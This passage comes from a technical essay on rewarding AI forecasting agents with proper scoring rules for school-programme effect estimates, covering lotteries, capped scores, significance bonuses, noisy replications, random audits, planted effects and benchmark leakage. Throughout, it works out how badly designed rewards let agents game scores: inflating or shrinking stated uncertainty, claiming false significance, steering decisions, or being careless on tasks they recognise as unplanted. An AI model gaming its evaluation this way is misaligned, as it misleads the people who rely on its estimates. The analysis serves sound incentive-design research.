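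The known remedies mostly rely on chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic way of picking a winner makes honesty strictly the best policy. Their own mechanism, ELF, builds on Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), who in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* paid each forecaster the difference between her score and the average of the others'. ELF turns this difference into a chance of winning the prize. With n forecasters and a proper score between 0 and 1,

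chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) · (own score − average score of the others).

A higher expected score now means a higher chance of winning, so honest reporting is again the best strategy. But good forecasters are barely more likely to win the lottery than bad ones. Suppose one agent reports 0.12 and another 0.24, the later value is 0.05, and the score is squared error scaled for effects between −1 and 1 SD. The agent that reported 0.12 has a 50.4% chance of winning.

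The mechanism can instead hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, this almost always picks the best forecaster. The number of questions needed can be very large, because a perfect forecaster among 99 hopeless ones wins each lottery only 2% of the time. For 100 forecasters, Frongillo and colleagues' bound is about 440,000 yes-or-no questions to find someone within 0.1 of the best on a squared-error scale, with 95% confidence. If everyone were honest, picking the top scorer would need at most about 1,500 questions.

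Frongillo and colleagues therefore require only approximate honesty. They pick the winner with a standard learning algorithm whose choice changes only slightly when a single report changes. It is then always a mistake for forecasters to report something far from their beliefs, and the number of questions needed grows with the number of forecasters no faster than if everyone were honest.

ELF requires a bounded score, which rules out the log score. Giving each AI agent its own score is simpler than running a contest. The usual reasons for a single prize are publicity and fewer payments, neither of which matters much for software.

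### Pass marks

A pass mark pays a fixed amount for any score above a threshold. Suppose an agent passes if its log score is at least T. A normal report with standard deviation s passes when the later value is within a distance w of the reported mean, where

w² = 2s² · (−ln s − 0.92 − T).

The agent wants this window as wide as possible. Setting the slope in s to zero gives s = exp(−1.42 − T), which depends on the pass mark but not on the agent's own uncertainty. For a belief of 0.12 with an SD of 0.071, the results are:

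| Pass mark | Chance of passing with the honest SD | Best SD to state | Chance of passing with that SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.147 | 96% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 0.054 | 55% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0.033 | 36% |

A low pass mark encourages agents to state intervals that are too wide, and a high one encourages intervals that are too narrow. Either way, agents with very different data would state the same SD, so the district would learn nothing about how precise each study was.

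Risk aversion has a similar effect to a low pass mark. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and receives 100 · (1 − squared error). Honestly reporting 75% earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% earns 75 whether the project succeeds or fails, so a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers it.

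A lottery helps with both problems. The developer rescales a bounded proper score to lie between 0 and 1 and uses it as the probability of winning a fixed prize. Since there are only two possible payments, any agent that prefers the prize to nothing wants the highest expected score, whatever its attitude to risk. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) study this for agents scored against each other's reports. They require that honesty give at least as high a chance of reaching any given score as every other strategy. The lottery meets this requirement but adds noise, so the payment distinguishes less clearly between careful and careless work. Holding separate lotteries for several groups of questions partly restores the distinction.

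If the developer knows exactly how risk-averse the agent is, she can adjust the payments instead. Liu and Saona derive rules for doing this under one standard model of risk aversion. They also show that if a rule has no lottery and must work for every degree of risk aversion in this model, the developer can learn little more from it than which outcome the agent thinks is more likely.

### Capped penalties

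The log score can fall without limit, so developers often put a floor under it. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for training language models to forecast events, notes that its floored log score is no longer exactly proper. This is because an agent at the floor loses nothing more by being even more wrong.

Suppose the log score on a yes-or-no question can't fall below −5. An agent that believes an event has a 1% chance expects an average score of −0.056 if it reports 1%. If it reports 0% instead, it expects a 99% chance of scoring 0 and a 1% chance of scoring −5, which averages −0.050. With this floor, the agent gains by rounding any chance below about 1.8% down to zero. This rounding may remove a small chance of a very large effect from its report.

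For a bell-shaped belief, a floor of −5 makes almost no difference, but a higher floor does. Suppose the developer wants no negative rewards and sets the floor at 0. If the agent that believes 0.12 with an SD of 0.071 reports honestly, its reward stops falling once its estimate misses by more than 0.13. It maximizes its expected reward by reporting an SD of 0.052, about a quarter narrower than its actual belief.

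On yes-or-no questions, the developer can avoid the problem by limiting the reported probability instead of the score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) raises any probability below one in a million to that value, and limits probabilities near 1 in the same way. An agent that calls an event impossible is then scored as if it had said "one in a million", so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The developer can also use a proper score that is already bounded, such as Brier's rule or, for effect sizes, the bounded version of CRPS that Bolin and Wallin proposed.

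### Paying for a decision and a forecast about it

Developers often want an answer as well as a confidence level. For instance, an agent might choose a headline finding and state the probability that a later study will confirm it. If the developer rewards both the finding and the forecast, the agent may prefer a finding that is sure to fail, because it can forecast that failure perfectly.

Whether this happens depends on the score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. If an agent chooses an answer with probability p of being correct and states p as its confidence, its expected score is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the agent does best by choosing that answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

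If the log score replaces squared error, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). A finding with a 50% chance of confirmation then gets −0.19 on average, while a finding that is certain to fail, reported with zero confidence, gets 0. The agent should therefore prefer a deliberate failure to any finding with less than about a 65% chance of confirmation. Damani and colleagues show that bounded proper scores avoid this problem if the reward for a correct answer is large enough.

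*Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) examines more generally which questions about a choice can be paid for without distorting the choice. In one example, a test asks the same four-option question four times, then asks for the chance of getting at least one answer right. A test-taker who gives a different answer each time gets exactly one right and can forecast this with certainty. An examiner can always ask for the test-taker's expected payoff, or her expected loss compared with the best choice, without distorting what she chooses. Asking how likely her choice is to be the best one is safe only in some problems.

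The difficulty disappears if the researcher can ask for the agent's full probability distribution. An agent that reports one for the effect of tutoring doesn't need to recommend anything, because the district can read off the 61% chance that the effect is above 0.10 SD and decide for itself.

Even then, the agent may have a stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely enough, and a forecaster who gets a kickback from the banquet hall. When the honest forecast is just below the mayor's threshold, slightly exaggerating the chance of rain barely lowers the forecaster's expected score and earns the whole kickback. The exaggeration does the mayor little harm, because at that point she is nearly indifferent between the two venues. She can restore honesty by subtracting the kickback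 from the forecaster's payment, but only if she knows its size.

A forecaster can also steer a decision to improve its own score. Suppose an agent believes that tutoring adds 0.12 SD, with a forecast standard deviation of 0.05, and that a summer school adds 0.20 SD, with a forecast standard deviation of 0.10. The district will run only the programme with the higher forecast and score the agent on that one. The agent expects a log score of 1.58 from tutoring and 0.88 from the summer school, so it gains by claiming that the summer school adds only 0.05 SD. The district would then run tutoring, and nobody would test the claim. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a similar example with Brier's rule. Its solution is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the chosen option turns out, with a small Brier term added.

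### Adding a bonus for significance

A developer who likes both accuracy and discoveries might add a bonus to the log score whenever the agent's stated 95% interval excludes zero. For the agent that believes 0.12 with an SD of 0.071, the honest interval runs from −0.02 to 0.26 and earns no bonus. If the agent raises its mean to 0.139 and leaves the SD alone, the interval just clears zero. The expected loss in log score is the squared shift divided by twice the variance:

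0.0186² / (2 × 0.0707²) = 0.035.

Any larger bonus therefore gives the agent a reason to make a false claim. A smaller bonus is enough if the agent changes both the estimate and the SD. Reporting 0.127 with an SD just under 0.065 also excludes zero and lowers the score by only 0.014.

The false claim is cheap because the expected score is nearly flat around the honest report. Small distortions cost roughly the square of their size, while the agent collects the whole bonus as soon as it crosses the line. The table shows how often agents would claim significance if effects scatter around zero with an SD of 0.10, every trial has a standard error of 0.10, and each agent picks its most profitable report:

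| Bonus added to the log score | Smallest distance of the honest mean from zero at which claiming pays (in honest SDs) | Share of studies claimed as significant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 5% |
| 0.035 | 1.56 | 12% |
| 0.35 | 0.94 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 64% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% |

A bonus of 0.35 equals the expected gain in log score from analysing the trial, and it makes agents claim significance seven times as often. At a bonus of 2, agents claim significance regardless of their data. Giving the log score ten times the weight has the same effect as cutting the bonus to a tenth, so it reduces false claims but never eliminates them. By Boutilier's theorem, the total score is proper only if the developer subtracts the bonus.

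The developer can still give discoveries extra weight by basing the reward on the later data. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) adds a fixed penalty to a proper score when the outcome falls outside the category rated most likely in the report, and proves that the total remains proper. For tutoring, the categories could be effects above and below 0.10 SD. The agent's honest report gives 61% to "above", so it expects a 39% chance of the penalty. If it shifted its report to favour "below", it would expect a 61% chance of the penalty and a worse log score.

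## What if the later data are noisy or measure something slightly different?

Most of the examples so far scored the agent against a later study large enough to measure the effect almost exactly. Real replications are rarely that large. A replication gives a second estimate with its own sampling error. If θ is the true effect and v is the replication's standard error, the evaluator sees y = θ + e, where the error e has mean zero and standard deviation v.

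Suppose the agent believes that tutoring adds 0.05 SD, and its uncertainty about that effect has an SD of 0.05. The replication has 400 pupils, so its standard error, v, is 0.10. The agent's error and the replication's error are independent, so their variances add up to 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125, and the agent should expect the replication's estimate, y, to vary around 0.05 with an SD of 0.112. A naive log score treats y as if it were the true effect, so the agent gets the highest score on average by reporting an SD of 0.112, more than twice its honest uncertainty. Its expected score is 0.77 with that inflated SD and −0.42 with the honest one. A district that took the inflated report at face value would put the chance of an effect above 0.10 SD at 33%, when the agent believes it is 16%.

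The usual calibration check fails in the same way. A well-calibrated agent's 90% interval for the true effect would contain the replication's estimate only 54% of the time, so the agent would look badly overconfident. Meteorologists have studied this problem more than most because their instruments are imperfect. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, illustrate it with a perfect weather forecast that appears too narrow when compared with noisy measurements. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, pointed out that ordinary proper scores favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth, so a forecaster who knows less about the truth can score better.

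### Adding the noise to the report

One fix is to ask the agent to forecast the replication's estimate instead of the effect itself. The honest forecast is then 0.05 with an SD of 0.112, and proper scores work as before. The district can recover the uncertainty about the effect by subtracting the replication's variance from the forecast's variance. But the agent has to know the size of the replication in advance. If the district plans for 400 pupils and recruits only 200, the right SD for the forecast becomes 0.15, and the agent loses reward because the district recruited fewer pupils than planned.

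The other repair is to ask for a belief about the effect and let the evaluator add the replication's sampling error before scoring. For a normal report with mean m and standard deviation s, the log score becomes

log score = −½ ln(2π(s² + v²)) − (y − m)² / (2(s² + v²)).

Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation*, prove that this works for any proper score if the evaluator knows the distribution of the noise. An agent with belief Q about the effect expects y to follow Q with the noise added. The evaluator converts every report the same way, so an honest report becomes the agent's prediction for y, and no other distribution has a higher expected reward under a proper score. With normal noise, different beliefs about the effect still give different predictions for y, so a strictly proper score stays strictly proper. The evaluator can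 also wait and use the replication's actual standard error, as long as the size of that error gives no clue about the effect.

Adding the noise to the outcome instead doesn't help. In 2012, Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir proposed a version of CRPS that compares the report with a bell curve around the observed value, rather than the observed value itself. *Properization* shows that the best report under this version is still the belief with the noise added, so the agent in the example would again state 0.112.

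The evaluator also has to get v right. Pupils in the same class share a teacher, and an analyst who ignores this might state a standard error of 0.05 when it is really 0.10. An agent whose honest SD is 0.05 would then score best by reporting 0.10. If the analyst instead overstates the standard error as 0.15, the agent scores best by reporting an SD of zero, which claims complete certainty. The choice of score also matters when there are gross errors, such as a coding mistake in the replication. Kleen (2024), in *Scaling and measurement error sensitivity of scoring rules for distribution forecasts*, finds that rankings by CRPS are less sensitive to such errors than rankings by the log score.

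### How much incentive survives the noise

A score can remain proper and still barely punish a dishonest report. The table shows how much expected log score the agent loses by misstating its SD of 0.05 when the evaluator adds the correct noise:

| Pupils in the replication | Standard error (SD) | Loss from claiming certainty | Loss from halving the SD | Loss from doubling the SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
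| unlimited | 0 | infinite | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 2.13 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

When a replication has 400 pupils, claiming complete certainty barely worsens the agent's score, because the replication's noise hides the difference. An evaluator would need about 700 such replications before the average scores of an honest agent and one that always claims certainty differed by two standard errors. With 1,600 pupils in each, about 85 replications would be enough, using less than half as many pupils in total. For checking stated uncertainty, a few larger replications seem a better use of money than many small ones.

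Noise can also reverse the ranking of two imperfect agents. An agent that halves its SD scores worse than one that doubles it when both are scored against the true effect, but better when both are scored against a replication of 1,600 or 400 pupils.

### Removing the noise from the score

For squared error, the evaluator can leave the report alone and correct the penalty. Let x be the reported effect. Then

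(x − y)² = (x − θ)² − 2(x − θ)e + e².

The middle term averages zero because e does, and e² averages v². The expected penalty is (x − θ)² + v², so subtracting v² leaves the squared distance from the true effect. This holds for any unbiased noise, bell-shaped or not. If the agent reports 0.05 and the true effect is 0.08, the raw penalty averages 0.0109 and the corrected one 0.0009. A single corrected penalty can be negative, so only the average over many studies is informative. Because v² doesn't depend on x, subtracting it doesn't change the best report or the gap between two agents on the same question. The correction matters when the evaluator wants to know how large the errors are, or compares agents scored against replications of different sizes.

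The derivation assumes that the replication's error is independent of the report. Suppose the agent copies the first trial's estimate, and the evaluator scores it against a reference that averages that trial with an equally large second one. The reference then includes half of the first trial's error. If each trial has a standard error of 0.10, the raw penalty averages 0.005. Subtracting the reference's variance, which is also 0.005, leaves an average corrected penalty of zero. The agent appears perfect, although its true mean squared error is 0.01. This correction therefore doesn't work when the later data come from a meta-analysis that includes the agent's own data.

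The same subtraction fails for absolute error, since the damage done by noise depends on how good the report was. With v = 0.10, the average penalties rise as follows:

| Distance between report and true effect (SD) | Rise in squared error | Rise in absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

Noise adds the most expected absolute error to a report that is exactly right, because it can only move y away from that report. When a report is far off, noise moves y closer to it about as often as further away. Noise can also change which report is best. If an agent gives an 80% chance to no effect and a 20% chance to an effect of 0.25 SD, its median is 0, but the report that minimizes expected absolute error against this replication is 0.031 SD.

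The interval score has the same problem, but worse. Scored against the true effect, the agent's honest 90% interval of ±0.082 has an expected penalty of 0.21, and an inflated interval of ±0.184 has 0.37. Scored against the noisy replication, the penalties are 0.77 and 0.46, so the inflated interval scores better. Noise adds 0.56 to the first penalty and 0.09 to the second, so subtracting a constant can't correct both. If the agent submits a full distribution, the evaluator can add the noise to it and score the 5% and 95% quantiles of the result. If the agent submits only an interval, the evaluator has to assume the distribution's shape first.

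Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021) prove in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* that only Savage's penalties for the mean, φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), where x is the forecast and y is the outcome, keep the expected difference between any two forecasts' penalties unchanged when an unbiased but noisy measurement replaces the truth. When the evaluator subtracts one forecast's penalty from another's, φ(y) cancels and the remainder is linear in y, so unbiased noise averages out. For medians and other quantiles, they show that a robust comparison requires a measurement without error.

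Even under squared error, more precise data make it easier to tell which forecasts are better. Hoga and Dimitriadis compared professional forecasts of US economic growth made one, two and four quarters ahead. The evidence that forecasts made closer to the date were better was more convincing when they used a more precise measure of growth.

### Proper scores and fair rankings

Suppose one agent's estimate has an SD of 0.05 and is scored against a replication with 400 pupils. A less informed agent's estimate has an SD of 0.08 but is scored against a replication with 10,000 pupils. If both report honestly and the evaluator adds the right noise to each report, the first agent's expected log score is 0.77 and the second's is 1.08. The less informed agent wrongly ranks higher, even though neither could gain by misreporting. Bach and colleagues note that a proper score doesn't guarantee a correct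 ranking across different noise levels. To guarantee one, the score must also be unbiased, meaning that its average over the noise equals the score the report would have earned against the true effect.

Ferro's error-corrected scores have this property. For a normal report, Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, give his log score, written here as a reward:

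corrected log score = −ln s − ½ ln(2π) − [(y − m)² − v²] / (2s²).

The bracket averages to the squared distance between m and the true effect, by the argument for squared error. The two agents' expected scores are now 1.58 and 1.11, which ranks them correctly, and each agent still gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. Ferro adds that without such a correction, a change in the quality of the observations can mask a real change in a forecaster's performance. A developer tracking an agent from year to year would face this problem whenever replications get larger.

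Individual corrected scores can be extreme, however. If an agent reports 0.05 with an SD of 0.02 and the replication finds 0.10, the corrected score is 12.4, although no report with that SD could score above 3.0 against the true effect. If the replication finds 0.25, the score is −34.5. Such an agent loses on average, but if a developer sets a minimum score, the agent is protected from the large losses while still benefiting from the inflated scores.

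Naveau and Bessac propose a correction that averages the ordinary score over the values the true effect might have, given the observation. They prove that the result has the same mean as Ferro's score and never varies more, provided that the evaluator knows how true values are distributed. A weather service can estimate this distribution from decades of records. For a school programme, the evaluator would have to supply a prior, which would then influence the reward.

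Suppose the evaluator assumes that effects scatter around zero with an SD of 0.10, and the replication's standard error is also 0.10. The evaluator will then halve the replication's estimate. An agent with good reason to believe in an effect of 0.20, with an SD of 0.05, should report 0.10 with an SD of 0.09, because that is what it expects the evaluator to believe after seeing the replication. Adding noise to the report is safer for rewarding agents that may know more than the evaluator. The evaluator can avoid unfair comparisons by using the same replications for every agent.

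### Errors that do not average out

All of these corrections assume that the later value is right on average. If it is too high by b on average, so that y = θ + b + e, the expected squared error is (x − θ − b)² + v². The agent then scores best by reporting θ + b, which includes the bias, instead of θ.

Published estimates are the obvious danger. Suppose the true effect of tutoring is 0.05 SD, trials have a standard error of 0.10, and journals print only significant benefits. The printed estimates then average 0.24 with an SD of 0.04. One agent reports the truth and another reports the typical printed value:

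| Report (SD) | Squared error against the true effect | Average squared error against printed estimates | After subtracting v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| 0.24 | 0.036 | 0.002 | −0.008 |

Subtracting the sampling variance leaves the wrong agent ahead. Averaging many published trials would make the problem worse, because the reference would look very precise while staying at 0.24. The scoring rule is still proper, but it rewards an honest forecast of what journals will publish rather than of the effect of tutoring. Training an agent on such a reference would teach it to exaggerate effects, which the switch from significance to effect sizes was meant to prevent.

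It is better to score agents against replications whose results will reach the evaluator whatever they show. With results selected by journals, the evaluator would have to work out from each agent's report which published estimates to expect, and score that distribution. This requires knowing exactly how journals select results, which nobody does. Even with that knowledge, significant estimates of small effects would carry little information.

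A replication in another district raises a different problem, because tutoring may work better or worse there. The statistical model in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) separates this variation from sampling error. In the model, a study's true effect is the value predicted from its characteristics plus a remainder with variance τ², and the measured effect also includes sampling error. Suppose effects in the two districts typically differ by 0.08 SD. If the evaluator adds only the sampling variance to the forecast's variance, the agent has a reason to state a forecast SD of 0.094 for the first district instead of 0.05. Adding τ² as well fixes this, but recruiting more pupils doesn't reduce τ, and estimating it takes several studies. If the second district uses volunteers where the first hired experienced tutors, the difference probably has a predictable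 direction. It then acts as a bias, and the agent will shift its estimate to match.

The analysis of the replication is another source of disagreement, because the district's analysts will face choices like those in the minimum-wage data. If they search for a significant result, the reference will be inflated just as the journals' estimates are. An evaluator can prevent this by finalizing the analysis code before the data arrive. Where several analyses are defensible, the evaluator can ask for the average result from a fixed list of them.

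Weather forecasters also have to choose between reference datasets, and Ramon (2023) quantifies the error from picking one arbitrarily when verifying seasonal forecasts. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) used a weather model's own starting conditions as the truth in their main comparison, then checked the result against weather station measurements. The AI models still beat the physics-based forecasts of extreme heat. A developer could likewise score agents against two reasonable analyses of the same replication and see whether the ranking holds.

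### What the question has to fix in advance

"What is the effect of tutoring?" has many correct answers, depending on how the effect is defined. If half of the pupils who win the lottery attend, and the offer helps only those who do, an effect of 0.05 SD for being offered a place corresponds to 0.10 SD for attending. That difference alone could decide whether the district pays for the tutoring. The answer also depends on which standard deviation the evaluator uses. A gain of 5 test points is 0.05 SD if the evaluator divides by the statewide standard deviation of 100 points, but 0.083 SD if the evaluator divides by the standard deviation of 60 points among the struggling pupils who applied. An agent that has learned which definitions the evaluator usually uses will therefore look more accurate than one that guesses the wrong definition.

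*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026), which tests models on 7,207 registered clinical trials, suggests how much such definitions can predict by themselves. A model trained on registry data removed 21% of the baseline error in predicted risk differences, although its data held no usable information beyond the outcome measured, the population and the comparison treatment. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the model knew what the treatments do. A question about a drug or a school programme should state the outcome, population and comparison, and a baseline forecast that uses these details would stop an agent from earning credit for them.

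For tutoring, a usable question might read: "Among fourth-grade pupils who enter the district's lottery next autumn, how much higher will the average score on the May state maths test be for those offered a place than for those not offered one, in SDs of this year's statewide scores?" The evaluator should attach the analysis code, including how it treats pupils who move away, and state whether the agent should forecast the replication's estimate or the true effect. If the target is the true effect, the evaluator must also explain how the score will allow for sampling error and, if the replication takes place elsewhere, for differences between districts. The rules should also cover what happens if the replication is never run.

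## What can replace the truth when it arrives late or never?

If nobody runs the replication, the evaluator needs something else to score the agent against. Substitutes range from more data on the same pupils to other agents' opinions about tutoring. The less directly a substitute measures the effect, the more assumptions the score depends on.

### Data held back from the agent

The quickest substitute is to hide part of the data from the agent. The district gives the agent the records of 200 of the 400 pupils, and the evaluator scores the report against the other 200 within minutes, allowing for their sampling error. This works well against p-hacking. Suppose the agent tries ten independent analyses of a programme with no effect and reports the most extreme one. It will claim an effect of about 0.27 SD, in one direction or the other, while the effect among the hidden pupils will average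 zero.

However, an agent that sees fewer pupils has a less precise estimate. The table shows the trade-off for an agent that relies on the data alone. The last column is the expected log score the agent loses by claiming complete certainty.

| Pupils the agent sees | Agent's standard error (SD) | Pupils held back | Standard error of hidden data (SD) | Loss from claiming certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
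| 300 | 0.115 | 100 | 0.200 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.141 | 200 | 0.141 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 300 | 0.115 | 0.81 |

An even split seems a fair compromise. Because an agent can start again with no memory of its earlier work, the evaluator can also swap the halves and score a second run. The average of the two estimates then uses all 400 pupils.

Hidden pupils come from the same study, so they share its flaws. Suppose parents sign their children up for tutoring instead of a lottery assigning places, and these children would have scored 0.15 SD higher even without it. If the true effect is 0.05 SD, both halves of the data will show about 0.20. An agent that spots the problem and reports 0.05 has an expected squared error of 0.043 against the hidden half. An agent that accepts the data and reports 0.20 has an expected squared error of 0.020, so the score favours the wrong agent. A milder problem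 occurs when classmates end up in both halves, because a good teacher raises the scores in both. Keeping each school entirely in one half fixes that, but no way of splitting the data fixes the self-selection.

The hidden data must also stay hidden. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) ran each coding agent in a sealed container, because in a trial run without isolation agents could look at each other's output files. Scores also reveal information about the hidden data, so a developer who tests hundreds of versions of an agent on the same 200 pupils and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck.

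### Random audits

A real replication has none of these problems, but few districts can afford one for every claim. Suppose the district can replicate one claim in 20. It draws the claims by lottery after the agent has reported, multiplies the score of each replicated claim by 20, and gives zero for the rest. If S is the score that a replication would produce, the expected reward is

(1/20) · 20 · S + (19/20) · 0 = S.

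The agent doesn't know which claims the lottery will pick, so it has the same reason to be honest about all of them. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a proper score stays proper even without the factor of 20, because the chance of a check multiplies every expected score by the same constant. The factor keeps the average reward at its original level, and is essential when some claims are more likely than others to be chosen for replication.

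The price is variance. If the score has mean μ and variance σ², and the district replicates a fraction q of the claims, the variance of the reward is

σ²/q + μ²(1/q − 1).

An agent that combines the trial of 400 pupils with past results has an expected log score of 1.23, with a standard deviation of 0.71 if the replications are very large. Auditing one claim in 20 and multiplying its score by 20 raises the standard deviation to 6.2. Much of that increase occurs because the average score is far from zero. If the evaluator subtracts the score of the "no effect, SD 0.10" baseline before multiplying, the mean falls to 0.35 and the standard deviation to 3.5.

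With that subtraction, the evaluator needs about 410 claims before the average gain of 0.35 is two standard errors above zero, but only about 20 of those claims need replication. If the district replicated every claim, 17 claims would be enough. Auditing therefore provides the same evidence about the agent with only slightly more replications, and it gives the agent a reason to be honest about 410 claims instead of 17.

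### Replicating only the striking claims

A district with a small budget may prefer to replicate only claims that would matter if true, such as those of at least 0.20 SD. The agent can then influence whether its claim is replicated by changing the estimate it reports. Suppose the reward is again the gain over the baseline, with zero for claims that nobody replicates. An agent that believes the effect is 0.12, with an SD of 0.071, earns nothing by reporting that. If it reports 0.20 with an SD of 0.107, its claim is replicated and its expected gain is 0.40. Under a penalty such as CRPS, the agent has an incentive to understate the effect instead. An agent that believes 0.24 avoids any penalty by reporting 0.19, because that claim won't be replicated.

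In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues analyse this problem for forecasts that guide a decision. As in the earlier choice between tutoring and a summer school, experts earn a score only on the option the decision maker picks, so they may gain by understating how well the other would work.

Their solution is to give every option some chance of selection and divide the score by that chance. The district can then still favour striking claims, for example by replicating half of those above 0.20 SD and one in 40 of the rest, and multiplying their scores by 2 and 40 respectively. If q is the chance of a replication, the expected reward for a score S is q · (1/q) · S = S, so the agent gains nothing by changing q. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that forecasters don't need to know q, as long as they trust that it is never zero.

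Chen and colleagues also prove that every scoring rule needs this randomness. Suppose some claims have no chance of being replicated, and two agents disagree only about those claims. Any set of reports has the same expected reward for both agents, so no score can make honesty the uniquely best policy for each of them.

A small chance of replication also gives a claim a huge weight if it is replicated. In an earlier example, an agent that reported 0.24 with an SD of 0.02 had a log score of −42.1 when the effect turned out to be 0.05. If that claim had a one in 40 chance of replication, its score would be multiplied by 40, for a reward of −1,684. Chen and colleagues show that the largest possible loss, which in their case falls on the institution that pays the experts, grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Capping the weight would give agents a reason to hedge again, so it is better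 to set a minimum audit rate and use a bounded score.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used such a scheme in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. In their study, 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the organisers would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two of the remaining 17 at random. Each of those 17 had a 2 in 17 chance of being chosen, which implies a weight of 8.5 (the inverse of that chance) for each of the two selected. By the usual criterion of a significant result in the same direction, 83% of the top 12 and 33% of the bottom 12 replicated.

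The replications had an average of 1,018 participants, 3.5 times as many as the original studies. Twenty audits of that size would need about 20,000 people, which is feasible for online experiments but a large undertaking in schools. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) observes that a decision maker who selects at random must sometimes choose an option that was forecast to be inferior. This drawback matters less for audits, because replicating a dull claim uses up some of the budget but doesn't require the district to adopt a programme that it expects to fail.

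### Planted effects

The evaluator can also create a dataset whose true effect it knows. For example, it can take the scores of 400 pupils who never had tutoring, pick 200 pupils at random, and add 5 points, or 0.05 SD, to each of their scores. The true effect is then exactly 0.05, so the score contains no replication noise and false precision gets its full penalty. If the evaluator adds nothing, the true effect is exactly zero. Gunsilius and colleagues' zero-effect trials and Rewolinski and colleagues' shuffled datasets were tests of this kind, although neither team used them to score effect sizes.

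Planted effects can also reveal errors that hidden pupils can't. For example, an evaluator who simulates the whole study can make motivated parents more likely to choose tutoring, then check whether the agent removes the resulting bias. But the simulation contains only the problems its designer thought of, and real datasets can have others, such as pupils who change schools, teachers who tutor the wrong group and test scores entered twice.

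An agent that trains on planted effects also learns how large they usually are. Suppose real programmes have effects that scatter around zero with an SD of 0.10, but the developer plants effects with a different spread. The table shows how a well-trained agent would then interpret an estimate of 0.24 from a real trial of 400 pupils.

| SD of planted effects | Effect the agent reports | SD it states | Expected log score on real programmes |
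|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.071 | 1.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.098 | 0.92 |

The agent in the top row does worse than an agent that never opens the data file and scores 0.88 by reporting the record of past programmes. Including too many tasks whose true effect is zero would cause a similar problem. The developer should include such tasks about as often as zero effects occur in real research, though nobody knows that rate very precisely. The developer could also tell the agent what mix to expect in each set of tasks.

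Agents may also recognise planted tasks. If the school test gives whole-number scores and the planted effect is 3.7 points, every tutored pupil's score ends in a decimal. Adding the same amount to every tutored pupil's score is also suspicious, because real programmes help some pupils more than others. An agent that can identify planted tasks can be careful on those and careless elsewhere, and its score will not reflect the carelessness. If the agent can't identify them, mixing one planted task into every 20 works like an audit of one claim in 20, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

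### Past studies with their results hidden

Evaluators can score an agent immediately on real data by using past studies that have already been replicated. For example, an evaluator could give the agent the data from a 2016 study, block every document published after 2016, and score the agent's report against a 2023 replication.

The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) introduces ReplicatorBench, a test built on past studies in the social and behavioural sciences. Agents have to find the information they need, register a plan, carry out the replication and interpret the result. Some of the studies replicated and others did not, so an agent that always confirms the original finding will do badly. The benchmark also grades the agent's reasoning and whether it kept to its plan.

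Such collections are small and are not a random sample of research. All 41 experiments in the study by Holzmeister and colleagues had a significant original result, because the organisers required one. In the 26 replications, the estimated effects averaged 45% of the originals. An agent could therefore score fairly well by multiplying every published estimate by 0.45, unless the baseline forecast already does so.

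Leakage is a more serious problem. Blocking later documents doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and training text from 2025 may include reports of the 2023 replication. Suppose an agent has memorised one replication result in ten to within 0.01 SD and estimates the other nine from its analysis. Its average log score rises by 0.20, more than half of the 0.35 it gains by analysing a trial of 400 pupils. Newer models are trained on more text, so they would appear better at estimating effects even if they had only memorised more results.

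Disguising the study helps only if the agent can't recognise its data, and famous datasets are easy to recognise. The safest items are replications published after the model's training cutoff, but there are few of them, and each becomes unsafe when the next model trains on more recent text.

### Scoring agents against each other

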